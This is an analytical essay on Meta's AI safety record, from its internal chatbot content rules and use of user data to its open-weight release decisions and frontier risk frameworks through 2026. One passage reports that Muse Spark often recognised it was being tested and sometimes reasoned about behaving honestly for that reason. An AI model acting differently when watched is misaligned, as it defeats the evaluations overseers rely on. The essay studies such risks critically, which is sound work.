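On 14 August 2025, Reuters published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, a report on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the other chatbots in Meta's apps. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

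Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version.

This is the most damaging event for the post's account of Meta AI. Raters and filters can only apply the rules they have, so if the rules call a romantic reply to a child acceptable, a rater who follows them will approve it, and the training may then reward it. According to Global News, the rules also let the assistant argue, on request, that white people are more intelligent than Black people. Llama Guard 2 would class that argument as unsafe under its default hate category, so on that point Meta's standard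 for its own assistant was looser than the one it offered to outside developers. The post does not discuss Meta's other chatbots or its AI characters, so the report is relevant to the post's promises only to the extent that the rules governed Meta AI itself.

In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the episode evidence that the company "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". Markey had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about AI chatbots in September 2023. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announces a broader agreement, reached in August 2026 with 51 attorneys general, on supporting teenagers and their parents.

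Meta's more recent measures rely heavily on parents. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert them if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it added supervision tools to the Meta AI app that show parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026). The April 2024 post did not mention teenagers. To judge the alerts, parents would need to know how often the alerts miss a child at risk. Self-harm was the category that Llama Guard 2 missed most often in 2024, though that is weak evidence about the system Meta uses now.

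### What happened to people's data

Meta said in its Llama 3 model card that the fine-tuning data contained no Meta user data. But in the April post, it said it would use people's ratings to improve "Meta AI and the models". Its assurance had narrowed by September 2024, when it said in its Connect post that it used public Facebook and Instagram posts, and what people shared with Meta AI, to develop its AI products. For Llama 3.2, the only data it ruled out was non-public posts and comments.

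The downloadable Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were themselves trained partly on user data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the model's card, which lists public posts and "people's interactions with Meta AI" among the training data. Meta trained the two models on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens but did not disclose how much of this came from its users. Llama 3 rarely repeated its training text word for word, but such repetition would be more serious in a model trained on private chats, and Meta cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

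In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would also use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. This broke no promise in the April 2024 post, but the post did not warn users that what they confided in the assistant might later be used to advertise to them.

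## The case for releasing the weights, and Meta's decisions since

### What Meta argued in April 2024

Near the end of the post, Meta says it gives its models away because it believes an open approach leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". To support the safety claim, it compares its models to open-source software, which it says is typically more secure because a whole community examines and repairs it. For innovation, it gives two medical examples: Meditron, a model meant to help health workers make decisions, and a Mayo Clinic tool that helps radiologists summarise scans. It gives no evidence about the size of the market.

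Because Llama 2's weights were available to download, Chen and colleagues (*MEDITRON-70B*, 2023) could build Meditron by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on medical papers and clinical guidelines. Meditron came within 5% of GPT-4 on medical benchmarks. Meta writes that it is "helping medical professionals with decision-making", but its developers advised against using it in medical practice without further tuning and testing, including randomised trials. Meditron is evidence that open weights speed up research, but not yet that they benefit patients.

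Meta does not mention in the post that it cannot take back a release, or that users can leave out the filters and undo the safety tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models.

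### Where the comparison with software breaks down

When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, they report it, a programmer writes a fix, and users install the new version. Each of these steps is harder with a language model. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, but they can't read its weights the way a programmer reads code, so they may find a failure without learning its cause. The fix is usually more training, which makes a bad behaviour rarer but may not eliminate it. Old copies of the model also still work after a fixed version is released.

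Old copies of software survive too, but a software flaw, such as a security hole in a web server, usually hurts the person running the software, who therefore has a good reason to update. A model that helps with crimes endangers other people, and the person running it may want exactly that version. Meta's comparison works much better for model flaws that hurt the operator, such as insecure code or a weakness to prompt injection, because developers want those flaws fixed and benefit when strangers look for them.

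### The critics' case and the reply from marginal risk

Critics of open release point out that it is permanent. For months after a model's release, users discover abilities and attacks that the developer could not have known about. If the model is closed, the developer can respond to what they find. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some very capable models, and recommended alternatives such as releasing a model in stages.

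Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied to arguments of this kind in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that a developer can neither withdraw open weights nor monitor their use. But a list of bad things people could do with a model does not show that releasing it makes the world more dangerous, since people may be able to do them already. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. They propose assessing it in six steps:

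1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Phishing shows how the steps work. Criminals already write deceptive emails by hand, and mail filters catch many of them. An open model could make the emails cheaper to produce and more convincing, but a filter that checks links and senders works the same whether a person or a model wrote the text, so the added risk may be modest. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models had already added to the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found too little research to judge the added risk for most kinds of misuse, including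 cyber attacks and biological weapons.

This is a better way to argue than listing dangers, and Meta's uplift tests follow the fourth step. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If developers compare each release with the models already available for download, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Developers also learn little from a release-day test about the tools people will later build around the weights.

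The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reached a similar view of the evidence in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found insufficient evidence either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The report supported Meta's freedom to release its current models but did not endorse open release of future ones.

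### The condition on the largest model

Meta wrote that "any final decision on when, whether, and how to open source" its largest Llama 3 model, then still in training, would follow safety evaluations in the coming months. In the preceding sentence, Meta said it remained committed to its general approach of opening the Llama 3 models. It did not say what result would lead it to keep the largest model closed.

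Mark Zuckerberg was a little more specific in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published the same day. He was inclined towards open release but had not committed to releasing everything. If a model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta thought it irresponsible to release the weights, it would withhold them. When Patel asked what such a change would look like, Zuckerberg said it was hard to measure in the abstract, because any product can behave badly and that is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. That test is reasonable for a hosted product but much weaker for downloadable weights, because users can remove the mitigation.

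In the post, Meta hoped that national safety institutes, including those in the United States and the United Kingdom, would help fill this gap by standardising threat models and tests, so that risks could be quantified and thresholds set. The results would guide companies in "deciding how and whether to release models". Meta made its release decision on its largest model three months later, without waiting for such thresholds.

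### July 2024: the 405B model

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024 and called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". According to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the company's tests had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in people's ability to carry out cyber attacks or attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Meta had therefore tested the model before deciding to release it, as promised. But the published cyber study could have detected only a large effect, and Meta again did not say what result would have stopped the release.

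Zuckerberg gave the broader reasons in a letter published that day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing models would not keep them from rival states, which are good at espionage and could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He also argued that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. He acknowledged Meta's own interest in releasing its models. The company does not make its money by selling access to them, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost some competitors. The theft argument is strongest for states with capable spies and does little to justify giving the file to everyone else.

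### November 2024: Llama in military hands

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military use. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help gather intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT. Meta responded that any such use was unauthorised and broke its ban on military applications, and that one outdated model hardly mattered next to China's own investment in AI.

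Meta was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little, since a small model with a small set of extra training data would have been easy to replace. But the case shows that the licence is a weak safeguard. Meditron and ChatBIT were both possible because the weights can be retrained, and the ban did not prevent ChatBIT.

Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This required an exception to the same ban. Meta argued that widespread use of American open models would serve the security of the United States and its allies. In practice, the ban now mainly restrained people who had no exemption and were willing to obey it.

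### 2025: written thresholds, and a more cautious tone

In February 2025 Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, which finally described results that would keep a model closed. It covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, Meta would rate it "high" risk and keep it inside the company until safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate". If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would rate it "critical" and stop development. Meta both wrote and applies these thresholds, so they fall short of the shared public standard it had hoped for in the post.

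In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025 about AI that surpasses humans, Zuckerberg wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had presented open release as generally safer.

### April 2026: Muse Spark stays closed

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. It offered the model on its website and in its app, with a private preview for selected developers (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool, "at least for the moment".

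Meta reported that Muse Spark reliably refused dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, and credited filtering of the pretraining data, safety training, and guardrails around the model. It had not mentioned data filtering of this kind in April 2024. For cyber attacks and loss of human control, Meta relied instead on its finding that the model lacked the abilities or tendencies needed to cause a catastrophe. The difference matters if a company later wants to release the weights, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may stop refusing after someone downloads it, while a model that lacks a dangerous ability will still lack it immediately after the download.

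Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an almost finished version of Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model they had seen, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because of this. Meta found early signs that this awareness affected behaviour in a small number of tests, none related to dangerous abilities, and went ahead with the release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the company monitors live traffic for differences between behaviour in tests and in real use. It can do this with a hosted model, but not with a downloaded copy.

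### How the new framework treats open weights

On the same day, Meta published a much more detailed second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It adds loss of control to the risks covered and keeps the three levels. A model is "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. Meta may deploy such a model only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

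Under the framework, Meta assumes that an attacker can only send prompts to a closed model but can also retrain an open one. To estimate the most that such an attacker could achieve with an open model, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject. The April 2024 post did not include this precaution.

The cyber test gives an idea of how the thresholds work. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. It gives the model ten attempts and counts a challenge as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure called pass@10. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

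pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds in 13% of single attempts therefore scores about 75%, which is Meta's threshold. A model that stays below the threshold in every category counts as "moderate or lower". If it reaches the threshold in any category, it is provisionally "high", and Meta will not deploy it until the company has run harder tests, such as breaking into a defended company network without setting off an alarm. The first stage is suitably cautious, but a strong coding model would probably reach the threshold, so the decision will often depend on the harder tests. Meta gives examples of these tests and leaves itself more room for judgement in them.

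The example for biological weapons is looser. If a model is above "moderate", Meta wants it to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous prompts. When people use known methods of attack, the minimum falls to 40%, so up to 60% of answers could be unsafe. Meta says it may require higher percentages for riskier deployments, and an open release would be an obvious reason to do so.

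The framework is stricter than the usual argument from marginal risk on one point. It counts outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta cannot dismiss an outcome merely because a rival's model already makes it possible. Meta does look at comparable models during its assessment, but this baseline limits the problem of small increases in risk adding up across releases.

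### August to October 2026: Meta opens weights again

Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Meta derived it from the larger Muse Spark 1.2 and released it under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, according to ICTbusiness. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 itself within weeks.

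On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words in which he calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, arguing that concentrated power has rarely served people well. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes his promise to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

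This argument does not depend on anyone repairing the weights, so it avoids the problem with the software comparison. But if safety comes from spreading power widely, the most powerful models are the ones that most need to be released, and Meta has kept those to itself. Letting billions of people use a model on Meta's servers spreads its benefits but leaves Meta in control of it.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. A large model no longer needs a data centre, so hardware costs are less of an obstacle to misuse than they were for the 405B model.

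Meta gave this version extra safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system ...", according to the model card quoted in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Meta is thus planning for users who leave the filters out. Lambert estimates that the training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. The training should stop casual misuse, but a determined user can still try to undo it by training the model further.

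Meta also says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently the successor to the April document. Meta does not say in the announcement whether the model passed because it lacks dangerous abilities or because it refuses to use them, and it directs readers to the model card for detailed results.

Meta promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". There was no sign of it by early December 2026, although Meta may have published it somewhere less visible. Meta had published a long report on the tests behind its decision to launch the closed Muse Spark, and another for Muse Spark 1.1. The April framework calls for a timely report with each release, and for an update when a closed model becomes an open one. A late report matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because Meta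 can no longer reverse the release if outside experts find a serious mistake in the report. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models, already hosts its own converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

The stronger models remain closed. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September through its paid interface for developers and its coding product (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). It would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on the same terms (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish those weights either.

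### What one company's restraint can change

Muse Spark Open was well behind the best downloadable models when it appeared. Lambert places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, two Chinese models released in July and August. Anyone seeking a model to misuse already had more capable options, so the release probably added less risk than its size suggests. Releasing the 405B model was riskier in this respect, since Meta itself described it as the first open model at the frontier.

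The same facts limit what Meta can achieve by keeping Muse Wonder closed. According to Lambert, without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western ones. Meta doesn't control what those developers release. Withholding one model therefore delays open-weight models with similar abilities only until another developer catches up and publishes its own.

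Such a delay helps more against some threats than others. Software companies can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, usually take much longer to build.

Meta has more influence over the models people actually use. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so good safety training in a Meta release may reach many ordinary products. That training will do little to stop someone who wants a dangerous model and can download a different one.
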